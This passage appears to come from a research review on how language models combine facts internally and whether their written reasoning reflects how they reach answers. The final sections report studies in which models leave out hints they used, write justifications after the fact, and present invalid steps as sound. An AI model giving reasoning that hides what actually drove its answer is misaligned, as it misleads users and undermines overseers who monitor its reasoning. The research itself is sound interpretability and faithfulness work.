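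The tasks explain part of the disagreement, because the two atomic numbers, like the facts in Greenblatt's sums, don't depend on each other, so good recall there doesn't imply good recall in a two-hop question. In two-hop questions, Biran and colleagues usually found the bridge entity about as often in failures as in successes, and Wang and colleagues corrected more wrong answers by amplifying the second fact (29% to 35%) than the first (18% to 21%). Both results suggest that the second lookup is the weaker step, though amplifying the second fact may also just push the model towards saying the right name.

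Biran and colleagues think feeding a state back repairs failures by giving the model another chance to look up the second fact, while Liu and colleagues attribute the same repairs to strengthening an answer the model had already partly recalled. Researchers could test this by feeding back only states in which the bridge entity is readable and the answer is not. If these repaired as many failures, a second lookup would be the better explanation.

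None of these studies separately examined the cases that look most like shortcuts from the outside, where a model gets the whole question right but the first sub-question wrong. Biran, Wang and Liu and their colleagues all excluded them, and Yang and colleagues did not sort their prompts by the models' sub-answers. If a model answers "radon" to the Tesla question but gives his age at death as 87, researchers could use the same methods to check whether 86 was readable while the model was producing "radon". Finding 86 would suggest that the model had the right age and failed to recall it when asked. Finding neither number would fit a shortcut, although the logit lens might have missed a number that was there.

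## Does the final answer depend on the intermediate answer?

A hidden state may contain the bridge entity even if the model doesn't use it. "Dallas" and "Texas" occur together so often that "Dallas" may activate a representation of Texas whatever the question is. The model could still use a stored link from Dallas to Austin to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. To test whether the answer depends on the bridge entity, researchers change the entity's representation inside the model and check whether the final answer changes to match. If they replace Texas with California, a model that uses the state to find the capital should answer "Sacramento".

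*J-Space*, an explainer from Hugging Face, gives the example "What is the number of legs on the animal that spins webs?", where the bridge entity is the spider. According to The Decoder, Claude's answer about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6 when the representation of "spider" was replaced with the one for "ant".

An experiment that changes the bridge entity shows that the final answer depends on it only if the new answer matches the new entity, because almost any damage can make a model lose the right answer. When Liu and colleagues disturbed a hidden state and the probability of the correct answer fell sharply, this showed that the state mattered, but not that the model was using the bridge entity in it. Yang and colleagues' nudges towards the bridge entity and Biran and colleagues' repairs also did not show what a different bridge entity would do.

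*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies models trained to take intermediate steps in hidden states instead of words. The researchers paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate results, then copied hidden states from one to the other. They measured how often the answer changed and how often it became the other problem's answer. At the start of the latent reasoning, these rates were 98.7% and 90.1%. At the second latent step, they were 91.0% and 71.5%. By the fifth, the other problem's answer appeared only 0.5% of the time. Someone who tested only the later steps would have wrongly concluded that the intermediate result didn't matter.

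A hidden state may already contain the final answer, so copying the whole state can transfer that answer along with the bridge entity. It is safer to copy only the part that represents the bridge entity, or to copy from a question with a different final answer. For example, a hidden state copied from a question about California's largest city into a question about a state's capital should still produce "Sacramento".

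Changing the intermediate answer sometimes changes the final answer to one that doesn't match it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested a model that accepts images by showing it a national flag and asking about the country's capital. Altering the model's representation of the country for a Canadian flag changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed the airport code from CPH (Copenhagen) to SIN (Singapore) instead of KIN (Kingston). The answer depended on the country in both cases, but the model completed the remaining steps correctly only in the first.

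### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California.

To find out what to change, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how parts of the network influence one another on the way to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which works roughly like this:

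1. A single unit in a feed-forward layer often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a substitute for these layers, made of "features" of which only a few are active at a time. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They look at the texts that activate a feature and label it, for example "Texas" or "say a capital".
3. They run the prompt through the substitute and correct its output wherever it differs from the original model's. They keep the attention patterns of the original.
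4. They calculate how much each active feature s contributes to each later feature t, as a(s) × w(s→t), where a is the feature's activity and w is the strength of the connection. The contributions to t add up to its total input.
5. They remove the least influential features and connections and group the remaining features by meaning.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "say Austin". The graph also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

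The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it answer with something other than a capital. The researchers then took the California features from the same question about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". They had not inserted the "say Sacramento" features, so the model still had to get from the state to its capital.

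This example shows that a model can work this way, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues selected cases where the method worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

Other researchers have found similar steps in open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations studied Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model, and traced a path from Dallas to Austin through Texas as well as direct paths. Arora, Wu and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), using the model's ordinary feed-forward units instead of a trained substitute. When they suppressed a group of units associated with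 Texas, the model named the capitals of other states.

For 50 questions of this kind, Arora and colleagues also adjusted a single unit associated with state capitals. In most cases, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The model had apparently identified the state but no longer went on to name its capital, although it may have answered "Texas" only because that word often follows "Dallas".

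### Two routes to one answer

Both paths push Claude towards "Austin", so its answer is the kind of mixture of recall and reasoning that Yang and colleagues expected. Different paths can add to an answer's score before the model converts it into a probability. The table shows two invented cases in which researchers replace Texas with California:

| | Mostly two-step | Mostly direct |
|---|---|---|
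| Points for "Austin" from the two-step path | 6 | 4 |
| Points for "Austin" from the direct path | 2 | 5 |
| Score for "Sacramento" after the swap | 6 | 4 |
| Score for "Austin" after the swap | 2 | 5 |
| Answer after the swap | Sacramento | Austin |

In the mostly direct case the answer stays the same, although the two-step path supplied four of the nine points for "Austin". A researcher who recorded only the answer would miss the path's contribution, which is visible in the probabilities. Each point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. If "Sacramento" had a score of zero before the swap, "Austin" was e⁹, or about 8,100, times as likely. After the swap it is only 2.7 times as likely.

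Real networks are more complicated, because one path can strengthen or weaken another. But the final answer can still depend partly on the intermediate answer, and a test that sorts every answer into "reasoned" or "shortcut" will miss this.

### Changing a stored fact

Researchers can also change a fact in the model's weights and then ask a composed question that depends on it. If they replace Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the model should give a different answer when asked who is married to the prime minister.

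*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds a test from chains of two to four Wikidata facts, keeping only chains whose facts GPT-J could recall separately. It then introduces invented changes to the facts. For example, one question asks where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, where Pixar is based. The changes make James Watt the creator, so the employer becomes the University of Glasgow, and they move the university to Beijing, so the correct answer becomes Beijing.

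They tried several ways of editing GPT-J on 3,000 such cases. ROME and MEMIT rewrite the feed-forward layers where the fact is thought to be stored, while MEND uses a second network to calculate the changes. Each case had three wordings of the composed question and counted as correct if GPT-J answered at least one of them correctly.

| | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Composed question correct | Composed question correct, with written steps |
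|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

With MEMIT, the compositionality gap rose from 59.5% to at least 92% (since 7.0/91.3 is about 8%). For real changes between 2021 and 2023, MEMIT got GPT-J to recall every edited fact, but the model answered only 0.3% of the composed questions correctly.

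Zhong and colleagues conclude that these methods hard-code facts locally instead of integrating them into the model's knowledge. The results with written steps support this conclusion. When the model writes out each fact, a stored link from the head entity to the old answer should matter less, yet accuracy stayed far below its level before editing.

The specific wrong answer a model gives can help identify stored links. Ju and colleagues counted a "shortcut failure" when an edited model answered every single-fact question correctly but still gave the old answer to the composed question. Suppose an edit changes the host of the next Olympic Games from Japan to France. A model with a stored link from the Games to Asia would still answer "Asia" when asked which continent will host them.

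They tested GPT-J and Llama 2 7B on Zhong and colleagues' questions with the same three editing methods. Depending on the model and method, 15% to 24% of cases had a shortcut failure on at least one of three wordings, and 9% to 12% had one on all three. More often, the model recalled the separate facts but gave neither the old answer nor the new one, which happened on at least one wording in 39% to 58% of cases. A case can count in both groups. A stored link to the old answer cannot easily explain this second kind of error.

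Ju and colleagues then tried to remove the links. They chose cases where the head entity and the old answer appeared together more than ten times in Wikipedia, found the units that contributed most to the composed answer, and set them to zero. In Llama 2 7B, the share of cases with a shortcut failure fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, but the share with a correct answer rose by less than 3 points with two editing methods and fell slightly with a third. The model seems to have replaced most of the old answers with other wrong ones. If the links had been overriding a working two-step route, the correct answer should have appeared more often.

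### Edits that do not reach the second step

An unchanged answer can also come from two-step reasoning with the old bridge entity. Suppose a model has learned to name Japan as someone's country of citizenship, but still represents her old country when working out the head of state. It will then name the old country's head of state, even without a stored link from her to that answer.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found evidence that this happens in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Shi fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on new facts. Afterwards they recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time, and before fine-tuning they had recalled 86% to 91% of the facts needed for the second step. But they answered only about 30% of 213 composed questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% for the same chains with the original facts.

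Shi looked at the hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the bridge entity, such as "the country she is a citizen of". In layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, this state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after it. So the model could usually name the new entity while its hidden state still resembled the old one.

Next, Shi replaced the state with the unedited model's representation of the new entity, taken from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on how the fact had been taught, to 54–55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% in any model. In many cases, therefore, the model could still perform the second step after the edit but was applying it to the wrong entity.

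The same replacement in the unedited models produced the new answer in 57% to 68% of cases. This is the Texas-to-California test on a much larger set of questions, and it suggests that these models often use the bridge entity when they answer. The other cases aren't necessarily shortcuts, since the models didn't always know the second fact and the replacement may sometimes have failed.

Shi also found a way to teach facts that avoids most of the problem. It adds a penalty to the training,

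‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where h is the hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the bridge entity and e is the model's own representation of the new entity. With this penalty, accuracy on the 213 questions rose from about 30% to between 62% and 71%. Shi did not remove any stored links, so links strong enough to resist every edit cannot explain most of the earlier failures.

To test whether the answer depends on the bridge entity, researchers also have to edit a fact before the last one. In 241 of the 300 two-hop questions from *MQuAKE* that Shi used for Qwen2.5, the edit changed the last fact, so the answer was the new fact the model had learned to repeat. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered more than 80% of these 241 questions correctly.

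### Sorting questions by route

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, tried to tell from hidden states which route a model takes on each question. They first labelled a question a "shortcut" if the model could still answer it with part of the question missing. They labelled it "latent reasoning" if the model needed the whole question, knew the separate facts and went through the bridge entity when it wrote out its steps. For Llama 2 7B, 1,878 of 4,728 two-hop questions counted as shortcuts and 328 as latent reasoning.

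They then applied the logit lens at the end of the head entity and kept the 1,000 highest-ranking tokens. An entity's attribute rate, AR, is the share of these tokens that appear in Wikipedia passages about it. They compared the bridge entity with the answer:

ARR = log(AR(bridge) / AR(answer))

A positive ARR indicates latent reasoning. In Llama 2 7B, the rates in the latent reasoning group were 58% for the bridge and 38% for the answer, which gives an ARR of about 0.4. In the shortcut group, the rates were 5% and 35%, which gives an ARR of about −1.9.

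This measure agreed with the labels for 90% of the shortcuts and 88% of the latent reasoning cases. But because shortcuts were much more common, it would class about 182 shortcuts as latent reasoning, along with about 288 latent reasoning cases, so only 61% of the cases it classed as latent reasoning would be right. The labels are also imperfect because, as with SOCRATES, some guessable answers may still come from real reasoning.

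To test whether the bridge entity affected the answer, Yang, Sun and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens related to it and converted the result back into a hidden state. In the latent reasoning group, this reduced the probability of the final answer, though less in Llama 2 13B than in the 7B model. Running the same test on shortcut cases would be a useful comparison, because suppressing the bridge entity should have little effect on those answers.

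Another of their experiments resembles a swap made in the text. They chose questions that a model could answer from memory and added a false fact about the first step to the prompt. For Llama 2 7B, the measure indicated latent reasoning in 46% of the cases where the model switched to the conflicting answer and 23% of those where it kept its original answer. For the 13B model, the figures were 58% and 21%. We would expect this difference if answers that depend on the bridge entity are easier to change by supplying a new entity. But a model can also follow a false statement in its prompt on questions it would otherwise answer by a shortcut.

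### Unnatural states and backup routes

Interventions can push a network into states that no real text would produce. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal activity. They also had to activate some replacement features more strongly than others, particularly those for places that weren't US states. If only a very strong intervention changes the answer, the features may have little influence at their normal strength.

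Damage from the swap is still a poor explanation for an answer that matches the replacement. If the swap had made Claude name a random state capital other than Austin, it would have had a 1 in 49 chance of naming Sacramento. The damage objection also applies less to Shi's replacements, because they came from the model's own processing of an ordinary sentence.

Researchers can check whether the intervention itself disrupts the model by replacing the representation of an intermediate entity with another representation of the same entity, which should leave the answer unchanged. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports this control for a model that reuses its layers to follow chains of ten facts. Inserting a different intermediate entity steered the final answer, while inserting a representation of the same entity, taken from a chain with different earlier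 relations, preserved the answer in 98.3% to 99.9% of cases.

This control can fail if a model represents the same entity differently in different contexts. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on their small model, the answer stayed the same more often as training continued, and this improvement coincided with the model's success on new combinations of practised facts. A swap may therefore leave the answer unchanged because the model can't use a representation from another context in the new question.

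A swap could also miss a real dependence if it is made in the wrong layer. In Qwen2.5, Shi found that inserting a bridge entity into layers 2 to 10 helped the second step, but inserting it into late layers did not. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes Claude's J-space, where the "spider" swap took place, as lying within a band of intermediate layers.

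Backup routes in the network can also hide the final answer's dependence on the intermediate answer. If researchers suppress Texas and the model still answers "Austin", the direct path from Dallas may have been enough, or another part of the network may have supplied Texas again. When Yang, Sun and colleagues blocked attention to the words for the two relations, the answer's probability hardly fell and sometimes rose. They suggest that other attention heads performed the same function.

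Replacing Texas with California is a better test than removing it, because the two-step route and the backup route then favour different answers. But the model may already have copied Texas to other words or later layers, where the swap doesn't reach it. Researchers can make the swap in several places at once and track the probabilities of "Austin" and "Sacramento". If "Austin" still comes first but "Sacramento" has become much more likely, the answer depended partly on the state.

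## Do written reasoning steps match the model's separate answers to them?

People who use a commercial model can often read the reasoning it writes, though they can't swap its internal representation of Texas for that of California. They can compare the written reasoning with the final answer, or with the model's answers when asked about a step separately. Researchers have called reasoning "unfaithful" for failing any of several such checks, although the checks show different things.

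### Three comparisons

Suppose a model is asked "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" and writes "The singer of 'Superstition' is Michael Jackson, so the answer is Lula." The same model answers "Stevie Wonder" when asked only who sang "Superstition", and "Lula" when it has to answer the whole question immediately.

| What is compared | Result in the example | What a mismatch shows |
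|---|---|---|
| A written step and the final answer in the same response | Mismatch, since Michael Jackson's mother was Katherine | The answer does not follow from the text, so something else helped to produce it |
| A written step and the model's answer to that step alone | Mismatch (Michael Jackson, Stevie Wonder) | The model's answer to the step depends on the setting, or varies by chance |
| The final answer with written steps and without them | Match (Lula both times) | Writing the steps may have changed the answer |

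If the model gives a different final answer when it doesn't write out the steps, that is usually a good sign for someone who wants to rely on them, because it suggests that writing them affected the answer. There is reason to doubt a step that doesn't match the final answer or the model's separate answer to that step.

Together, the results in the example suggest that "Michael Jackson" was a slip and that the model reached "Lula" without using it. If the model had also named Michael Jackson when asked separately, the written step would have accurately reflected a false belief, and the answer would more likely have come from a stored link between the song and Lula.

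### Steps that don't lead to the answer

Researchers need only a transcript to check whether the steps lead to the final answer, so they can do it long after a test. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) calls a chain of thought consistent if its steps lead to the answer. He distinguishes consistency from faithfulness because a model can settle on an answer first and then write a consistent chain of thought.

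Santano had Claude Opus 4.6 read each question, reasoning chain and answer and check for six faults in a fixed order. The chain may not address the question, may contain arguments that point in incompatible directions, or may be incoherent. The answer may contradict the chain's conclusion or not reflect considerations in the chain, or the chain may be too thin to have produced the answer.

Across three models and several safety tests, the share of inconsistent transcripts ranged from 0% to 26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, on multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from. In one case, its reasoning about a software build file ended by favouring "evaluation", but it answered "pretraining".

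Only a minority of the flagged transcripts contained such contradictions. Most had reasoning that was missing or too thin, and Gemini's service returns only a summary of the reasoning, which could make a full chain look thin. The scanner also made mistakes on 60 test transcripts, many of which Santano had altered to introduce a fault. Its precision was 0.96 and its recall was 0.71, and it put none of the five self-contradictory chains in the right category. The 26% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model's answer contradicts its reasoning.

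### Answering each step in isolation

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used a model's separate answers to sub-questions as its written reasoning steps. The model, a relative of Claude 1.3, first split a question into sub-questions. It then answered each one in a fresh conversation that did not contain the original question. When a sub-question depended on an earlier one, the model inserted the earlier answer into the later one. Finally, it received the original question with all the sub-questions and sub-answers, and chose a final answer.

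Asking each sub-question in a separate conversation can block influences that a chain of thought would hide. Suppose a user adds "I think it's Katherine" to the question about "Superstition". If the model writes all its steps in one response, the remark is in its context when it names the singer, and it may write "Michael Jackson" because that leads to Katherine. The chain is then consistent and doesn't mention the remark. A fresh conversation that asks only who sang "Superstition" doesn't contain the remark, so nothing in it favours Michael Jackson.

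The researchers tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections, including yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA. They compared it with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote sub-questions and sub-answers in a single response:

| | Ordinary chain of thought | Sub-questions in one response | Sub-questions in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
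| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answer changed after a mistake was inserted in the steps | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The middle column helps separate the effect of sub-questions from that of isolation. Writing sub-questions made the model rely much more on its steps but did not protect it against the user's suggestion. Isolation did, but it lowered accuracy. The model scored 79.7% with solved examples and no reasoning, so isolation kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from an ordinary chain of thought. Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question, which may also explain why GPT-5.1 did worse when it received sub-questions one at a time.

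Even when the model answers each sub-question in isolation, the user's suggestion can still influence it, because the suggestion is in its context when it chooses the sub-questions and when it gives the final answer. A model with a stored link from "Superstition" to Lula could also produce two correct sub-answers in isolation and then use neither. The inserted mistakes changed only a third of the final answers, but the model may still have used its steps in the rest. For example, one question asked whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The correct years are 1996 and 2004, so a mistake that moved The Shins to 1998 should leave the answer unchanged.

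None of these figures measures how often ordinary written steps disagree with isolated answers. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, where they asked models to judge their own steps in a new conversation. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, and searched the solutions with correct final answers for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", steps that are clearly invalid but that the model presents as sound.

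In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. It tried one set of values for n = 2, found that they failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n ≥ 2. Its answer, n = 1, is correct, but its solution contains no such examination. In a new conversation, the same model judged the step an obviously invalid deduction.

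Shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers had models solve the problems with confirmed shortcuts again, 65% of the new solutions also had shortcuts, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Models trained to reason at length before answering took shortcuts about 17 percentage points less often. Arcuschin and colleagues take a model's ability to spot the bad step as a sign of awareness. That may be too strong, because asking whether a step is invalid directs attention to a flaw that the model may have missed while writing.

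### The same answer without the steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested how much a model's answer depended on its written steps. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the early-answering test, they cut off the written steps after each sentence and made the model answer with what remained. In the inserted-mistake test, they replaced one sentence with a wrong version and let the model continue from there.

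The results varied greatly by task. Shortening the chain changed the answer 44% of the time on algebra problems, averaged over the cut points, but only 2% of the time on easy school science questions. Inserting a mistake changed the answer 52% and 7% of the time, respectively. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the written reasoning. The model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, and since 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%. This inherited error, which the researchers had planted, shows that the answer depended on the written step.

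The model answered 96% of the science questions correctly with or without a chain of thought, while on algebra the chain raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. The steps matter less when the model can answer correctly without them, which probably explains much of the contrast between the two tasks. But the steps can affect answers without making them more accurate. On a set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cutting it short changed more answers than on any other task except algebra.

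Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, writing out the steps changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. They interpreted this as less faithful reasoning in the larger model, but it could also mean that the larger model could take the same steps without writing them out. If a model can add two numbers correctly without writing anything, the written addition may still describe roughly what it did. Newer models can answer far more questions immediately, so their answers with and without written steps will match more often, whether or not those steps describe their reasoning accurately.

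*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found evidence against treating an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. The model's answers stayed the same mostly on questions where it already had a strong belief, but its reasoning was more likely to be unfaithful where its belief was weak.

Comparing only the answers can also miss an effect of the written steps. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) suppressed the reasoning of five open models that answer questions about images. Accuracy often barely changed, and the changes ranged from −2 to +6 percentage points depending on the model and the test. But without the reasoning, every model spread its probability over more possible answers in the four tests where they measured this, so the written steps had made the models more confident even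 where they made little difference to accuracy.

### Influences that the steps leave out

Written reasoning can be consistent, and each step can match the model's separate answer to it, even when the text omits the reason for the final answer. To test for this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

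In 2025, Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer placed in the question's metadata. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models mentioned a user's suggested answer about half the time, and a hint that appealed to consistency about a third of the time. The model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did.

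These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young had earlier used three methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance. The higher rates in the 2026 test may therefore reflect differences in scoring as well as in the models.

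A planted hint is also unusual, so Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether models leave influences out of their written reasoning without one. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that should have opposite answers, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" when asked if the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. It usually answered "no" again when asked if the salt flat is south of the river, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

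To exclude random errors, they asked every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question in general, and the less accurate answer went in the same direction. The rates were:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
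| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning before it answers | 0.04% |

The low rates are hard to interpret because the researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs, or roughly 97, are still ambiguous despite their filtering. DeepSeek-R1's rate amounts to only 18 pairs, few enough that ambiguity could explain them all. GPT-4o-mini's rate is too high for ambiguity to explain.

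Rewording a question may instead change which facts the model recalls, as it does for separate sub-questions. In about half of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, only the stated facts changed, such as the release date given for the same film. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model selects facts to fit its answer, because it gets the fact right in one version and wrong in the version where the error supports its usual "yes" or "no". In another 18% or so, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which differences in recall cannot explain. The researchers could also partly predict the bias from the model's hidden states before it began to reason.

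### Following information from the question to the answer

Hint tests catch only the influences that researchers think to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a more general account. They consider the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A, and ask whether information about the answer passes through the chain or goes directly from the prompt to the answer. A faithful chain has to meet three conditions:

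- Sufficiency: the chain settles the answer, so the uncertainty left after reading it, H(A | C), is low.
- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Otherwise there is a direct path from prompt to answer.
- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

To measure the direct path, they stop the answer's tokens from drawing on the prompt through attention, and compare the model's probabilities with and without this block:

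direct effect = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / p′(a)]

Here p(a) is the normal probability of answer a, p′(a) is its probability with the prompt blocked, and the sum runs over all answers. Suppose a user suggests that Stevie Wonder's mother was named Katherine. The model writes that her name was Lula, but then gives "Katherine" a probability of 90% and "Lula" 10%. If blocking the prompt reverses these probabilities, the direct effect is 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.8. If blocking changes nothing, the direct effect is zero. A second method measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt's tokens and in the chain's tokens.

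One test of the measures used two models that had changed their answers after a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. The measures based on uncertainty and sensitivity correctly ranked Qwen as more faithful, but a measure of necessity that blocked the chain ranked the models in the wrong order. This is a weak test because, with only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time.

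A chain of reasoning that ends with "so the answer is Lula" will usually pass the tests of sufficiency and completeness, however the model arrived at the name. It may also pass the test of necessity. A model could recall "Lula" from a stored association, write steps to fit it, and then copy the name from its own text into its final answer. Changing the name in the text would then change the answer, even though the earlier steps did not contribute to it.

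Jia and colleagues also used the account in training. In one method, only the chain's tokens could contribute directly to updates of the model's weights. They trained a model this way on mathematics without hints, then gave it wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a normally trained model, but its reasoning reflected the hint, at least implicitly, in about 90% of those cases. With ordinary training, this share fell over time.

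Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure dependence between the steps as well. They have a language model work out which earlier steps each step logically needs. Suppose a chain states that the singer is Stevie Wonder, that the song came out in 1972, and that his mother was Lula. The step about the mother needs the singer but not the year. If the year also affects the probability of "Lula", the model depends on something that the logic of the text doesn't account for. They define

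unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

where D₂ is the information that steps get from the earlier steps they need, and D₁ is the additional information they get from the rest. Inefficiency is the share of all this information that goes into steps, like the one about the year, that never lead to the answer.

To test the measure, they gave Qwen3-30B its own earlier answer, told it that an expert agreed, and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithfulness of the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 5.5% to 7.7% on multi-hop questions. When they gave it a hidden outline of the steps instead, the unfaithfulness of the whole chain rose from 26.0% to 32.8% on the multi-hop questions.

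The main result is that answers with higher unfaithfulness were also more uncertain, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. Unfaithfulness was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct. Some of the correlation with uncertainty is expected, because if the necessary steps already make an answer almost certain, the other steps can add little.

This measure cannot detect the memorised link from "Superstition" to Lula, because it counts only what the steps add once the question is known. If the link were strong enough, the steps would add almost nothing. Jia and colleagues' test of the direct path is better suited to detecting the link, as long as the chain doesn't state the answer.

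Liu and colleagues also tried to train models to reason more faithfully, with modest results. For Qwen3-4B on one set of mathematics problems, ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised unfaithfulness from 17.3% to 19.8%. The best of the new methods brought it down to 18.3%, still above the original 17.3%.

### Rationalisation, slip or silent correction?

A model may write a coherent chain to justify an answer it has already reached. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge over 1,000 chains from four models. Of the 790 that ended in a correct answer, the experts judged 185, or 23%, to be unfaithful. Across all the unfaithful chains, they classed about 42% as justifications made up afterwards and most of the rest as broken chains of reasoning.

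However, the experts could see only the text. The most common sign of unfaithfulness they recorded was a skipped step, but a model that can combine facts without writing out the step may have taken it anyway. The text would then be incomplete, but the steps it does contain could be accurate. The experts also judged 189 chains with wrong answers to be faithful, as we would expect when a model makes a mistake and bases its answer on it.

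A mismatch may also be a slip. In the solution to the Putnam problem, Claude wrote that a = 3, b = 3 and c = 2 satisfy the equation for n = 1. They don't, since the left side is 15 and the right side is 8. But the calculation that followed used b = 2 and c = 3, which do work. Claude had apparently found a valid example and swapped two of its values when writing it down. Someone who checked only the stated values would conclude that the answer was unrelated to them.

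The closest evidence that models silently correct written errors comes from Zhao and colleagues. They began a model's reasoning with a false statement about an image, such as which side of an object faces the camera, and let the model continue. The model often chose the correct option even though its reasoning supported a wrong one. The models best at resisting false statements also contradicted their own reasoning most often. These models presumably took the answer from the image and ignored the text. Because the researchers wrote the false statements, models may treat their own errors differently.

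A silent correction still makes the chain unfaithful, but the written error may not reflect a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that writes "Michael Jackson" in its reasoning but gives "Lula" as its final answer may know who sang "Superstition".

Asking the same questions repeatedly can help tell these explanations apart. Suppose the model names Stevie Wonder in 95 of 100 separate conversations. If it writes "Michael Jackson" in about 5% of its chains, slips are enough to explain the mismatch. If it writes "Michael Jackson" in 60% of chains when a user has suggested Katherine, the suggestion is influencing the step. To test for silent correction, a researcher can insert "Michael Jackson" into the chain and let the model continue. If it still answers "Lula", it is not using the singer named in the chain.

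## How useful are agreement checks for monitoring AI systems?

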